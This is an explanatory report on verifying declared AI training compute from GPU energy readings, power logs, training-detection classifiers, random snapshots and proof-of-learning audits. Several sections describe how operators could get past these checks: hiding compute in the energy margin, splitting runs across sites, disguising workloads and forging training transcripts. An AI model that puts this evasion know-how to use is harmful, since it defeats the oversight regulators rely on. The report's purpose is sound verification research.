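Two assumptions here favour the investigator: the meter is accurate, and the declared work really ran. The operator controls everything else, including the numbers the chip multiplies, the number format of any hidden work and the chip's clock speed. These choices affect the energy per operation. On an NVIDIA A100, a 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers multiplied. Multiplying zeros uses less energy because fewer transistors switch.

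This range lets the operator hide work. If the operator declares 10¹⁸ operations, the investigator has to accept an energy reading of up to 2.19 million joules, because honest work could use that much. But if the operator chooses numbers that take little energy to process, the declared work uses only 1.10 million joules. The other 1.09 million could power about 2.1 × 10¹⁸ hidden operations in an 8-bit integer format, which use as little as 0.51 picojoules each.

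The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Kimpson and colleagues combine the two limits in a bound, β, which is the most hidden computation that the meter cannot rule out. They express it as a share of what the chip could do if it ran the declared format at full speed for the whole period. If *h* is the share of that capacity used by declared work, β is the smaller of

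energy limit: *h* × (highest − lowest declared cost) ÷ hidden cost + overhead term

time limit: (1 − *h*) × speed of hidden format ÷ speed of declared format

The overhead term covers uncertainty about the power the chip draws for anything other than computation, which spans 41.2 watts in the paper's measurements. With the paper's figures, the energy limit is about 2.14*h* + 0.26. The time limit is 2 × (1 − *h*), because the A100's peak speed doubles with 8-bit integers. As declared work increases, the meter can rule out less hidden computation, but the chip also has less time to do it. The two limits meet at β = 1.16, when declared work takes up 42% of capacity. In this worst case, the chip could perform 16% more hidden operations than it could perform in the declared format if it did nothing else, and the meter could not rule this out.

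That bound may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that the operator can make every source of energy use as favourable as possible at once. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested an actual deception. They compared an honest job on numbers that take more energy to process with the same job on numbers that take less, plus hidden 8-bit work, and matched the energy use of the two. They hid 41% of the chip's capacity this way. Under their assumptions, the true worst case for their A100 is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

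More information lowers the bound. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it. The last column multiplies β by the example fleet's full capacity over 30 days, 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That figure only illustrates the scale, because Kimpson and colleagues studied single A100s and give no bound for a whole facility.

| What the investigator knows or assumes | β | Hidden operations in 30 days, scaled to the example fleet |
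|---|---|---|
| Energy used and the declared number format | 1.16 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 8.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as the language-model layers tested | 0.071 | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| The chip's overhead is that of a chip in use, never a cold one | 0.059 | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |

Re-running the declared work helps because the investigator can measure how much energy it uses instead of allowing for the whole range. But β falls to 0.34 only if the investigator knows the clock speed of the operator's chips, and Kimpson and colleagues say no method of establishing it is ready for use. If the clock speed is unknown, β stays at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues also assume that the investigator's chips use nearly the same energy per operation as the operator's. Four A100s of the same model agreed to within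 2–3%, but if the difference were larger, as it might be between manufacturers, β would be about 0.54.

The largest improvement comes from the third row, which restricts what the hidden work can be. The operations that used the least energy in the experiments multiplied zeros, which computes nothing useful. Kimpson and colleagues therefore measured layers from a trained language model processing real text, which used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. They tested only two arrangements of one layer, and a determined operator might find useful work that uses less energy.

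An operator training an advanced model in secret would probably use a 16-bit floating-point format, since 8-bit integers are poorly suited to the task. If the investigator can assume this, β falls from 1.16 to 0.66, or to 0.23 when re-running is also possible. The format may also matter legally, because the EU threshold counts floating-point operations, while the lapsed US executive order also counted integer ones.

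Some of the measurements probably overstate how much a power meter would reveal. Kimpson and colleagues read energy from a counter on the chip, but a meter on the power cable would also pick up cooling and power supply losses. They also could not vary the clock speed, so an operator who could might hide more.

Kimpson and colleagues found that if energy per operation and overhead can vary freely within their ranges, a second-by-second power log reveals no more about the amount of computation than one energy total for the whole period. An operator could then keep only the total and delete the log without weakening this check. They expect that the log would reveal more under a more realistic model, which limits how fast a chip's power and clock speed can change. Detailed signals can also help identify the type of work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026)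 used them to detect training hidden among other jobs.

### Shared chips and split runs

Several jobs can run on one chip, and the chip's total covers them all. Erben and colleagues note that a GPU's utilisation cannot be measured separately for each process. If half a chip's work was training and half was answering users, the investigator has to rely on the operator's account of the split. Operators could avoid the problem by training on dedicated chips, but this might slow jobs that need to exchange data.

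Splitting one run across several sites makes it harder to notice. Two sites with 5,000 chips each could share the example run, and each site's total would rise by only 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and Thiergart warn that operators evading a treaty would probably spread their training this way, so inspectors may need to monitor fairly small data centres. An investigator who receives the totals from both sites can easily add them up.

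If the sites belong to different cloud providers, each provider sees only its own part of the run. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information about their customers, much as banks do to detect fraud. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends a safety margin, such as setting the threshold for each separate check at half the overall limit. That threshold would expose the two-site run but not one spread evenly over ten sites.

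A customer could also use the providers one after the other, using 10,000 chips at each for 15 days. If the providers recorded speed, both would see the customer computing at 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, fast enough to reach the threshold in a month. If they kept only quarterly totals, each would calculate an average of less than 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend recording speed as well as the total.

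Hourly bins could also help link sites that worked on a run together. If the chips at two companies started within the same hour, paused together several times and finished on the same day, coincidence would be unlikely. The investigator could make that comparison a year later only if both companies had kept their bins for the same months and had set their clocks correctly.

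## Telling training from other work with fine-grained logs

Daily and hourly logs can show that 10,000 chips were busy for a month, but a fleet answering users' requests may be just as busy as one training a model. Fine-grained logs can often distinguish the two, because training makes the chips' power draw rise and fall at regular intervals.

### Where the rhythm comes from

In each iteration of training, every chip works on its own share of the batch. The chips then combine their results, and none can start the next batch until the slowest has finished. Chips draw a lot of power while they calculate and less while they exchange data and wait. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) puts the high-power phase at 55–80% of each cycle.

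One cycle often takes about a second, but this depends on the model, the batch size and the hardware. Ko and Zhu assume between 0.5 and 1.5 cycles a second. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives iteration times of one to ten seconds for language models trained on H100s, and notes that some measured power swings repeat only once every tens of seconds. Ko and Zhu assume that power drops by about 30%, whereas *EasyRider* (2026) says a large cluster can shed 80–95% of its load in a fraction of a second. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes faster fluctuations that may also occur during the high-power phase, repeating 5 to 30 times a second.

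Because all the chips in a training run pause together, the swings in their power use add up. Scher and Thiergart cite fluctuations of tens of megawatts across a data centre during the training of Llama 3.1 405B. Chips that handle separate requests from users don't wait for one another, so their swings mostly cancel out. If 10,000 chips each swing by 200 watts, the total swings by 2 megawatts when they swing together, but typically by only about 20 kilowatts when their timing is random.

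### What averaging does to the rhythm

Suppose a chip repeatedly draws 700 watts for 0.7 seconds and then 490 watts for 0.3 seconds. In half-second bins, its log alternates between 700 and 574 watts, so the repeating pattern is visible. In 60-second bins, every entry is 637 watts, and the log is identical to that of a chip drawing a steady 637 watts. If each iteration takes 1.01 seconds, a minute no longer holds a whole number of iterations, but the entries stay within one watt of 637.

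The same happens with any rhythm. Treat the swing as a wave of height *A* that repeats *f* times a second, and average it over a window of *w* seconds centred on time *t*:

(1/*w*) ∫ *A* cos(2π*fs*) d*s*, from *t* − *w*/2 to *t* + *w*/2 = *A* cos(2π*ft*) × sin(π*fw*) / (π*fw*)

Averaging keeps the wave's frequency the same but multiplies its height by sin(π*fw*) / (π*fw*). Since a sine never exceeds 1, at most 1/(π*fw*) of the height remains, and none remains if the window holds a whole number of cycles. The table gives results calculated from this formula.

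| Averaging window | Share of a one-second rhythm that survives | Share of a ten-second rhythm that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 64% | Over 99% |
| 1 second | None | 98% |
| 60 seconds | None, or about 0.5% at most if the timing is slightly off | None, or about 5% at most if the timing is slightly off |
| 1 hour | Under 0.01% | Under 0.1% |

Chips average power readings before software can read them, but over periods too short to matter here. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) found that an A100 reports the average of 25 milliseconds out of every 100, and that an RTX 3090, a consumer GPU, averages the full 100. Averaging over 100 milliseconds preserves 98% of the amplitude of a power cycle that repeats every second.

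The spacing of readings matters as well as their averaging. A log needs more than two readings per cycle to show the true frequency of a chip's power swings. If software reads the chip once a second while its power swings 0.9 times a second, each reading falls slightly earlier in the cycle than the last, and the log shows a false pattern that repeats every ten seconds. Brief snapshots taken once a minute would catch some highs and some lows, so they would show how widely the power varies, which a one-minute average would not. But they would not show the order of the swings.

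Coarse readings record the average level of activity much better than its short-term pattern. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026), a GPU did steady matrix multiplication for 50 minutes. Reading its counters every 30 seconds instead of every second changed the utilisation estimate of about 55% by less than a quarter of a percentage point. A minute-by-minute log can therefore support a good estimate of total computation even if it contains almost no trace of individual iterations.

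### Four tests of detection

Four studies from 2026 tested whether software can recognise training in detailed readings. Three took their readings from real chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) instead simulated the power draw of a whole data centre.

| Study | Signal | Readings per second | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine counters, on nine types of GPU | 1 | 98.15% accuracy from 5-second windows, 98.21% from 30-second windows |
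| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data-centre power | 20, but 2 are enough | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current drawn by one H200 | 10 million | 97% accuracy |
| Kimpson | Current drawn by one H200 | 200,000 | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged as undeclared work |

Rahman and Tajdari ran training, inference (the use of a finished model) and non-AI programs such as rendering and cryptocurrency mining, for about 117 GPU-hours in total. They cut the readings into time windows and calculated 166 features for each, including averages, measures of spread, and how closely each reading resembled those from 1 to 20 seconds earlier. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, classified each window. It mislabelled 3.06% of the non-training windows as training.

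A five-second window contains only five readings of each counter, too few to show a one-second rhythm, so the classifier must also use other clues, such as how much the readings vary and how memory use changes. Accuracy stayed at 98–99% for windows of up to two minutes. This does not show that coarser logs would work, because a two-minute window still held 120 readings of each counter, while a log averaged over two-minute intervals would hold only one value per counter for the same period.

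Rahman and Tajdari also found that a chip's general level of activity is not enough to identify training. They measured how much computation an H100 did for each byte it moved to or from memory, and 101 of 286 non-training setups fell within the range typical of training. They therefore recommend a two-step classifier for practical use. The first step uses all the features to decide whether the work is AI at all. The second separates training from inference by the shape and timing of changes, ignoring the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed. Time bins of a minute or more would remove most of the information the second step uses.

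The classifier was over 99% accurate on types of GPU missing from its training examples, so a regulator might not need a separate version for every product. The workloads were less varied than the hardware. Runs lasted about three minutes on average and used at most eight GPUs. None involved serving many users at once, which is what an operator would most likely be doing instead of training.

Kimpson and colleagues looked for the rhythm of training iterations in one series of power readings for the whole site. The rhythm is hard to detect because it drifts when a slow chip or a congested network delays every iteration. Their software cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures the strength of each frequency in each frame. It then traces the strongest frequencies from frame to frame, avoiding large jumps. Training produces one strong frequency that drifts slowly,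 while simulated inference does not. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of training with a steady rhythm, but only 59% when the rhythm drifted slightly.

Kimpson and colleagues' method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. It fell to 32% when the meter took 20 readings a second but averaged each over a full second, which is consistent with the formula above. These requirements don't apply to every method of detecting training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier worked with one reading a second because it used nine signals from each chip and did not depend on the rhythm alone.

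The method may not suit every run either. The search covered rhythms of 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second, so a large run with ten-second iterations would fall below that range. An investigator could extend the search to slower rhythms by using longer frames.

The main weakness is that the data are simulated. Kimpson and colleagues took the training side of the simulation from Ko and Zhu, who based it on published measurements but could not test it against a real facility's power data because companies keep that data private. Kimpson and colleagues designed the inference side themselves and have not compared it with real recordings. When they tested a real A100, the rhythm changed its power draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts, because a single chip has no others to wait for. The rhythm should be much stronger in a large cluster, but they have not yet measured one. In Copos and Peisert's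 *Catch Me If You Can* (2020), one power sensor was enough to identify programs running on a whole rack of real machines, but these were scientific computers and the operator was not trying to hide anything.

A rhythm also does not prove that a chip is training. Kimpson and colleagues warn that large batches of inference can produce a similar rhythm, and that an A100's power management produces a slow oscillation. If the rules allow small training jobs, those leave rhythms too.

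Gargiulo and Kulp used far more detailed readings of a single chip. They recorded 17 public language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 non-AI workloads, for five seconds at a time. Their classifier was 97% accurate on models that were not in its training data. Their probe cannot directly register changes as slow as one cycle a second, so the software measures the size of the faster ripples in the current, which rises and falls with each iteration.

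Accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 94.6% when the sampling rate was cut 256-fold, the largest reduction tested. The phases of training differed most clearly at frequencies below 200 cycles a second, so a few hundred or a few thousand samples a second might be enough. But the inference recordings covered only the stage in which a model reads a prompt, not the stage in which it writes an answer, which loads the chip quite differently.

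Kimpson took a different approach that needs no examples of training. The operator declares what it will run, and the investigator makes reference recordings of that work. Software learns the patterns of the declared work from these recordings and flags anything else. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. When the software ran as a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 episodes of undeclared training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Only about half an hour of those 8.8 hours was inference and the rest was idle, so the false-alarm rate for a busy chip is still uncertain.

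An alarm from this monitor means that the work was undeclared, not that it was training. Undeclared non-AI programs set it off almost continuously. The monitor also depends heavily on its reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of all of them, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, so the mistake was obvious. But when idle time was missing only from the recordings used to learn the declared work, the idle time in the recordings used to set the alarm threshold pushed the threshold too high. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms. An investigator should supervise the reference recordings, and can catch this failure by running known training on the chip to see whether the monitor reacts.

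Operators who disguise training can lower detection to 27–88% of individual windows in the hardest cases that three of these studies tested.

### Readings once a minute or less often

Nobody appears to have measured how well software can separate training from inference with readings a minute or more apart. Rahman and Tajdari list other sampling rates as future work. Their runs were also too short to test this, since a three-minute run would fill only three one-minute bins. For *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (2026), Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues collected four weeks of minute-by-minute readings from GPUs in everyday use, but used the data to model energy consumption.

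This gap matters because NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence takes readings once a minute by default. A regulator could obtain a year of these readings and still not know how often a classifier using them would be wrong.

The closest evidence comes from the MIT Supercloud, a research cluster whose operators labelled 3,430 jobs by the type of neural network. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used one minute of data from each job, with 540 readings from each of seven sensors. It reduced these 3,780 numbers to 28, which described how much each sensor's readings varied and how the sensors varied together. A random forest used those 28 numbers to identify which of 26 network designs was running. It was right 90–93% of the time, or 82% if the minute came from the start of the job.

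In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) divided each whole job into either 100 or 1,000 equal windows and kept only the average or the standard deviation of each sensor in each window. Their best classifiers still identified the network design with at least 95% accuracy. Using 100 windows instead of 1,000 made little difference.

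Weiss and colleagues used windows that grew with the length of the job. With 100 windows, each lasts one minute for a 100-minute job and more than 14 minutes for a day-long job. The result suggests that coarse averages can contain a lot of information about what a chip is doing. It may be somewhat inflated, because many jobs used several GPUs and the researchers split the data by GPU recording, so recordings from the same job could appear in both the training and the test data.

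Neither MIT study can show whether coarse averages separate training from inference, because every labelled job was training. Telling one network from another may be easier, since networks differ in how much memory and power they use, and averages preserve those differences. But a chip training a model and a chip serving the same model to many users could have similar average memory and power use.

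Slower patterns might help distinguish training from other work in a minute-by-minute log. Training runs pause every few minutes to save a copy of the model, according to *EasyRider*, and these pauses can last longer than the dips between iterations. If a cluster's power fell by 80% for 20 seconds, the average for that minute would drop by about 27%. User demand for inference also usually rises and falls over the day, whereas training continues at night. Both clues are plausible, but inference run in large batches around the clock would not show the daily pattern, and nobody has published error rates for either.

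### Keeping results instead of readings

An operator could analyse its detailed readings, save the result for each time window, and then delete the readings. This would be a middle option between keeping the full log and keeping only coarse averages.

The smallest useful result is one score per chip for each 30-second window: the classifier's estimated probability that the chip was training. At one byte per score, the hypothetical fleet of 100,000 chips would produce about 105 GB a year, compared with 39 TB for its compressed one-second log. A score is better than a yes or no because an investigator can choose the threshold later. A regulator looking for a secret run might accept more false alarms than a cloud provider that wants to avoid accusing its customers.

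Scores can also be more informative together than separately. Kimpson and colleagues combine one score from each five-minute window into a test of a whole day. They first compare the score with those of 5,000 simulated windows in which inference takes the place of the main training run:

*p* = (1 + number of those windows that score at least as high) / 5,001

They then convert *p* into a measure of evidence, *e* = 1/(2√*p*), and multiply the values of *e* from successive windows. If there is no main training run, *e* averages about 1, so the product rarely becomes large. They raise an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 gives *e* ≈ 35, so two in a row are enough to trigger it. If every window instead gives *p* = 0.1, *e* is about 1.58, and the product takes 16 windows, or 80 minutes, to pass 1,000.

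In 2,000 simulated days without a main training run, this test raised three false alarms. It needs only 288 scores a day for an entire site, so an investigator could run it on archived scores long after the operator had deleted the power readings. But it assumes that false alarms in different windows are independent. At a real site, one unusual but legitimate job could produce high scores for weeks.

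Another option is to keep the features the classifier uses instead of the raw data. This saves little or no space for the counters. Rahman and Tajdari's 166 features would take 664 bytes per window at four bytes each, while the compressed readings from a 30-second window take only about 370 bytes. Keeping features saves far more space for electrical waveforms, which are too large to archive continuously. Gargiulo and Kulp's 30 features would take 120 bytes, while the five-second recording they come from takes about 100 MB.

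Features may not protect secrets much better than readings do. The 28 numbers in Tang and colleagues' work were enough to identify a network's design most of the time. A probability of training reveals less about the design, but it still shows when a run began and ended.

Saving only summary features also prevents the operator or investigator from running new kinds of analysis on old data. Gargiulo and Kulp's first classifier sometimes missed a brief dip in the current because it calculated each feature over the full five seconds, and the dip barely changed the result. They added a rule that looks for the dip directly, and detection in their hardest test rose from 48–88% to at least 98%. The new rule works from the waveform, so they could not have applied it to their existing recordings if they had saved only the 30 features.

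Deleting the readings also makes errors in the scores permanent. Gargiulo and Kulp published two versions of their classifier, and Kimpson tried both on recordings of a chip reading prompts. One version labelled 2.4% of the windows as training, and the other labelled all of them. An archive of scores from the latter version would show weeks of training that never happened. An operator should therefore record which software version produced each score, and an investigator should check a sample of scores against the readings before they are deleted.

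### Reconstructing a run a year later

All four studies either classified short windows or monitored activity, simulated or real, for at most a day. None tried to reconstruct a weeks-long training run from a large cluster's old logs. To do that, an investigator would have to combine thousands of separate classifications to work out which chips took part, on which dates, and how much computation they did.

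A small classifier error rate can mislabel a large amount of computation. The example fleet of 10,000 chips, averaging 30% utilisation, performs 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. If it only served users, and a classifier wrongly labelled 3.06% of that work as training, the mislabelled work would total 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the EU threshold. For a fleet of 100,000 chips, the same error rate would produce 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost three times the threshold. The investigator should therefore look for many chips that the classifier labels as training over the same long period, instead of adding up every window with that label.

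Even then, the chips may have worked on several small models instead of one large one. One-second readings could help separate the jobs by showing which chips slow down and stop together, but none of the four studies tested this. Kimpson and colleagues note that, without separate energy measurements, their method cannot determine how large a run is or which of several permitted runs produced a particular rhythm.

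Besides the log, an investigator using Kimpson's method would need reference recordings of the declared work, made over several days. In a small test with reference recordings from a single day, the software flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. If the operator has since replaced its chips or changed its software, the investigator cannot make new recordings under the old conditions. So the original recordings would have to stay in the archive for as long as the readings or features they help to interpret.

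## Keeping random samples and fingerprints instead of a full history

An investigator needs the full log to reconstruct a run from second-by-second readings. An operator could instead keep a very small part of the record for years, as long as that part is chosen at random. If the operator cannot predict which moments will be kept, it has to act as though any of them might be.

The best-known design of this kind, Shavit's, samples the model in a chip's memory instead of the chip's power or activity. The samples could reveal things that power readings can't, such as what data the model was trained on.

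### Snapshots at random moments

Each chip in a large training run holds one part of the model's parameters, called a shard. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) interrupts the work at random moments, on average once every ten days, to copy the shard. The copy goes to the operator's storage, and its hash is kept where the operator cannot change it. The timing is random because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in the parameters of a harmless model just before each copy.

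The hash takes 32 bytes, while the copy could take up to 80 GB, the whole memory of an H100. The hypothetical fleet of 100,000 chips would make about 3.65 million copies a year. The hashes for that year would take 117 MB. If each copy covered the chip's whole memory, the copies would fill 292 PB and cost the operator about $88 million a year in ordinary storage, or $3.5 million in an archive, at the prices assumed earlier. Actual copies would be smaller, because the firmware needs only the parts of memory that hold parameters.

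Copying also takes time, and a pause on one chip can hold up the whole run. With 10,000 chips, one would pause every 86 seconds on average. If each pause lasted two seconds, the run would lose about 2% of its time. Shavit therefore recommends the lowest snapshot rate that still catches large runs.

The operator also keeps a training transcript, which contains the run's settings (including the random seed), the training data in the order the run used it, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the model saved at intervals. For every hash an inspector finds, the operator must produce the transcript of the run that led to that shard. The transcript shows how much computation the run had used, and therefore whether it broke a limit.

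Shavit's proposal is a high-level design with several unsolved problems. The firmware cannot easily identify which parts of memory hold parameters or distinguish training a model from simulating the climate. Until it can, some chips will need an exemption, and the guarantee will cover only the chips the operator lets the investigator monitor.

### How many chips to inspect

An inspector checks a chip's serial number, reads its stored hashes, and looks for signs that someone has tampered with the logging. To catch a forbidden run, the investigator needs to find only one chip that took part and holds a snapshot from it. Shavit calculates how many randomly chosen chips that takes:

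*s* ≥ [log(1 − *p*) ÷ log(1 − (*H* ÷ *aTC*) × (1 − e^(−*fT*ₘ)))] × (*T*ₘ ÷ *T*)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | Chips to inspect in each inspection period | About 23 |
| *p* | Desired probability of catching the run | 90% |
| *H* | Size of the run, in FLOP | 1.04 × 10²⁵ |
| *a* | FLOP one chip performs in a day | 3.46 × 10¹⁹ |
| *T* | Length of the run, in days | 30 |
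| *C* | Chips the operator owns | 100,000 |
| *f* | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| *T*ₘ | Length of an inspection period, in days | 30 |

*H* ÷ *aT* is the smallest number of chips that could finish the run in time, here 10,000. Dividing this by *C* gives a 10% probability that a randomly chosen chip took part. The term 1 − e^(−*fT*ₘ) is the probability that a chip in continuous use makes at least one snapshot during the inspection period. With 0.1 snapshots a day and a 30-day period, this is 95%. Each inspection therefore has a 9.5% chance of success, and about 23 inspections give a 90% chance that at least one succeeds. The last factor spreads the inspections out if the run lasts several periods.

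A snapshot from before the run crossed the legal limit does not prove a violation, because the operator could have stopped training before reaching the limit. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the limit, and *H* and *T* describe the second half of such a run. In the example, the whole run would have lasted 60 days.

The formula assumes that snapshots stay available until the inspection. By this report's calculation, if the operator could delete them after seven days, the chance that a chip in continuous use held one would fall from 95% to about 50%. The inspector would have to check about 45 chips instead of 23, even if the inspection happened on the last day of the run. A week after the run ended, inspections would find nothing. If the hashes and copies last for years, 23 inspections are enough whether the inspector arrives the next day or a year later.

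Operators can do little to avoid detection by changing how many chips a run uses and for how long. Shavit finds that using fewer chips for longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, even if the run takes 100 times as long, because each chip goes through more rounds of inspection. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely.

Small runs are much harder to catch. Shavit assumes that chips run at their peak speed, so a run needs fewer of them and is harder to detect. Under that assumption, catching runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP by an operator with 100,000 H100s takes about 770 inspections a year. Catching runs the size of GPT-3 (3 × 10²³ FLOP) would take about 24,000. For ten million faster chips worldwide, Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors could catch the 10²⁵ FLOP runs if each checked 1,000 chips a year. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had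 280 inspectors in 2021.

### Random windows of telemetry

An operator could sample ordinary telemetry in the same way, with no new hardware. Suppose it keeps 30 randomly chosen five-minute windows of its one-second log each month and deletes the rest. The chance that at least one window includes a given activity is

1 − (1 − share of the month the activity fills)^(number of windows)

If 30 random windows are kept from a month, the chance that at least one catches work filling 10% of the month is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. For work that fills 1% of the month, about seven hours, the chance is about 26%. A run that lasts all month appears in every window.

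The windows would cover 0.35% of the month. For the fleet of 100,000 chips, they would take about 135 GB a year, compared with 39 TB for the full compressed log. Software can recognise training from windows of a few seconds to a few minutes, so each window is long enough to classify. But an operator might evade the software by disguising its work. If the software recognised only half of the windows containing a disguised job, the chance of catching work that fills 10% of the month would fall from 96% to 79%.

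The investigator should choose the windows, and only after the operator has committed to the readings. Choosing one window a day is safer than choosing 30 at random from the month, because a long job cannot fall between daily windows. The windows should also cover the same minutes on every chip, because otherwise nobody could see which chips had slowed down and sped up together.

Samples like these show what kind of work the chips did but are a poor measure of how much. If training filled 10% of the month, an estimate from 30 random windows would typically be off by about five percentage points. With one window a day, the investigator could date the start of a run only to within two days. A three-hour failure would have a one-in-eight chance of appearing, so the samples would miss most of the shared interruptions that help link chips to one job. Cumulative totals and hourly bins fill these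 gaps and take little storage, so random windows work better as a supplement to them than as a replacement.

### Re-running part of the training

A hash and a transcript prove little until somebody checks that the transcript is true. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so Shavit adapts a method called proof of learning. The investigator picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, the investigator trains from the earlier checkpoint on the data the transcript lists and checks that the result is close to the later one.

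Operators won't want to hand over their data and models for this, so Shavit proposes a sealed analysis. The operator first gives the investigator only hashes of the transcript, and later loads the selected pieces into an isolated computing cluster that both sides trust. The cluster checks the pieces against the hashes, re-runs the training, and reports only whether the pieces passed. Scher and Thiergart say it would be hard to get computers that both sides trust.

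If verifiers re-run only part of a training run, an operator could forge its record by joining records of different runs. Random checks would probably miss the false joins because there would be so few. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore recommends applying tests that take little compute to every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in how much the parameters change. It also describes code that appears to train a model but overwrites the parameters with values hidden in the data. An operator could also present one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended, to stay under a FLOP limit. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from random parameters that a short seed can regenerate.

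Another defence is to make the operator commit to the data and settings before training begins, when it cannot know which shards the chips will copy. This does not work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its training data during training, because that data does not exist yet. No known method rules out every forgery, and an operator with enough chips might use more computing power to forge a transcript than the real run used.

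### Deciding what to keep before deleting the rest

Proof of learning normally requires the operator to keep every checkpoint until the check, and checkpoints take far more space than hashes. *OVIG* (2026), for example, has the trainer store checkpoints at regular intervals, publish a single hash covering all of them once training ends, and open only the intervals that auditors select.

In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) delete most checkpoints much sooner. At the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data), the trainer commits to that epoch's checkpoints with a single Merkle root. A random draw then picks segments to check, and the trainer keeps those and deletes the rest. This cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17.

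The chance of catching a partly invented run follows the same formula as for telemetry windows. If a trainer skipped 10% of the training and made up the record for it, checking 29 segments would expose this with 95% probability. When Nguyen and colleagues tested ten segments, 31–49% of the runs with 10% invented passed, compared with 2–4% of those with 30% invented and none of those with half invented.

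They also tried to catch the invented runs from statistics about each training step, without re-running anything. These runs reused real statistics with a little noise added, and no statistical detector did much better than chance. An archive of such statistics therefore can't replace checkpoints if the operator supplies the statistics.

This scheme has two weaknesses that matter for a retention rule. If the trainer sees the draws as they happen and knows there will be only ten, it can cheat freely after the tenth, so Nguyen and colleagues suggest giving every segment its own independent chance of selection. Random draws are also poor at finding a single altered segment, with a calculated detection rate of only 1.5–12%. The models had at most 500,000 parameters, and Nguyen and colleagues have not yet built the ledger that would hold the commitments.

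*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that checks training while it runs, so the trainer need not save checkpoints for a later audit. At every update, the software multiplies the parameters by a fixed matrix to get a much smaller set of numbers, then hashes the result. A cheat has to alter many parameters at once to leave this fingerprint unchanged. The software also repeats randomly chosen updates and checks the outcome, which makes such large alterations easier to catch. With these checks, training a two-billion-parameter language model took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

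This leaves a signed chain of small records that anyone can check years later. But the practical version relies on a program that runs on the trainer's own machines, with its code scrambled to keep the trainer from forging its output. That may be good enough for a research leaderboard, which Liu and Sharma built it for, but a state that wanted to hide a training run would have far more resources to break it.

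### The cost of making training repeatable

Repeating a training run usually gives a slightly different result even when nobody has cheated, so the hashes don't match. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Different GPUs add in different orders, and the differences between the models grow over many steps. The investigator then has to accept an approximate match, so someone could cheat undetected if the changes were small enough.

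Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, removed the differences between GPUs by recording how the trainer's chips rounded. The trainer calculates with extra digits, rounds after each layer of the model, and logs the direction whenever another GPU might have rounded the other way. An auditor on a different GPU copies those choices. The trainer and auditor got identical models on three types of NVIDIA GPU, so they could compare 32-byte hashes instead of full sets of parameters.

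The rounding logs took 18–22 MB per training step for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, and 91–105 MB for an image model, depending on compression. Saving GPT-2's parameters at every step would have taken over 140 times as much space. But at 18 MB a step, a run of 100,000 steps would need 1.8 TB of logs, and Llama 3.1 405B is more than 3,000 times the size of GPT-2. Training also took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long. The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 of the logged rounding choices per step, but nobody could tell in advance which ones.

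Researchers have more recently tried to avoid the logs altogether. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out how three generations of NVIDIA GPUs round and order their additions. Their software reproduces the GPUs' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary CPU, without extra work by the trainer.

Trainers can also fix the order of operations so that every repetition gives the same result. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a leading Chinese model, describes doing this throughout training with "minimal performance overhead", mainly to make faults easier to find. Other papers report larger slowdowns. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a loss of about 20% in matrix multiplication speed when engineers rewrote the code that runs finished models. According to *DASH* (2026), deterministic mode can lower throughput by up to 37.9%,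 though the paper's scheduling method recovers part of this.

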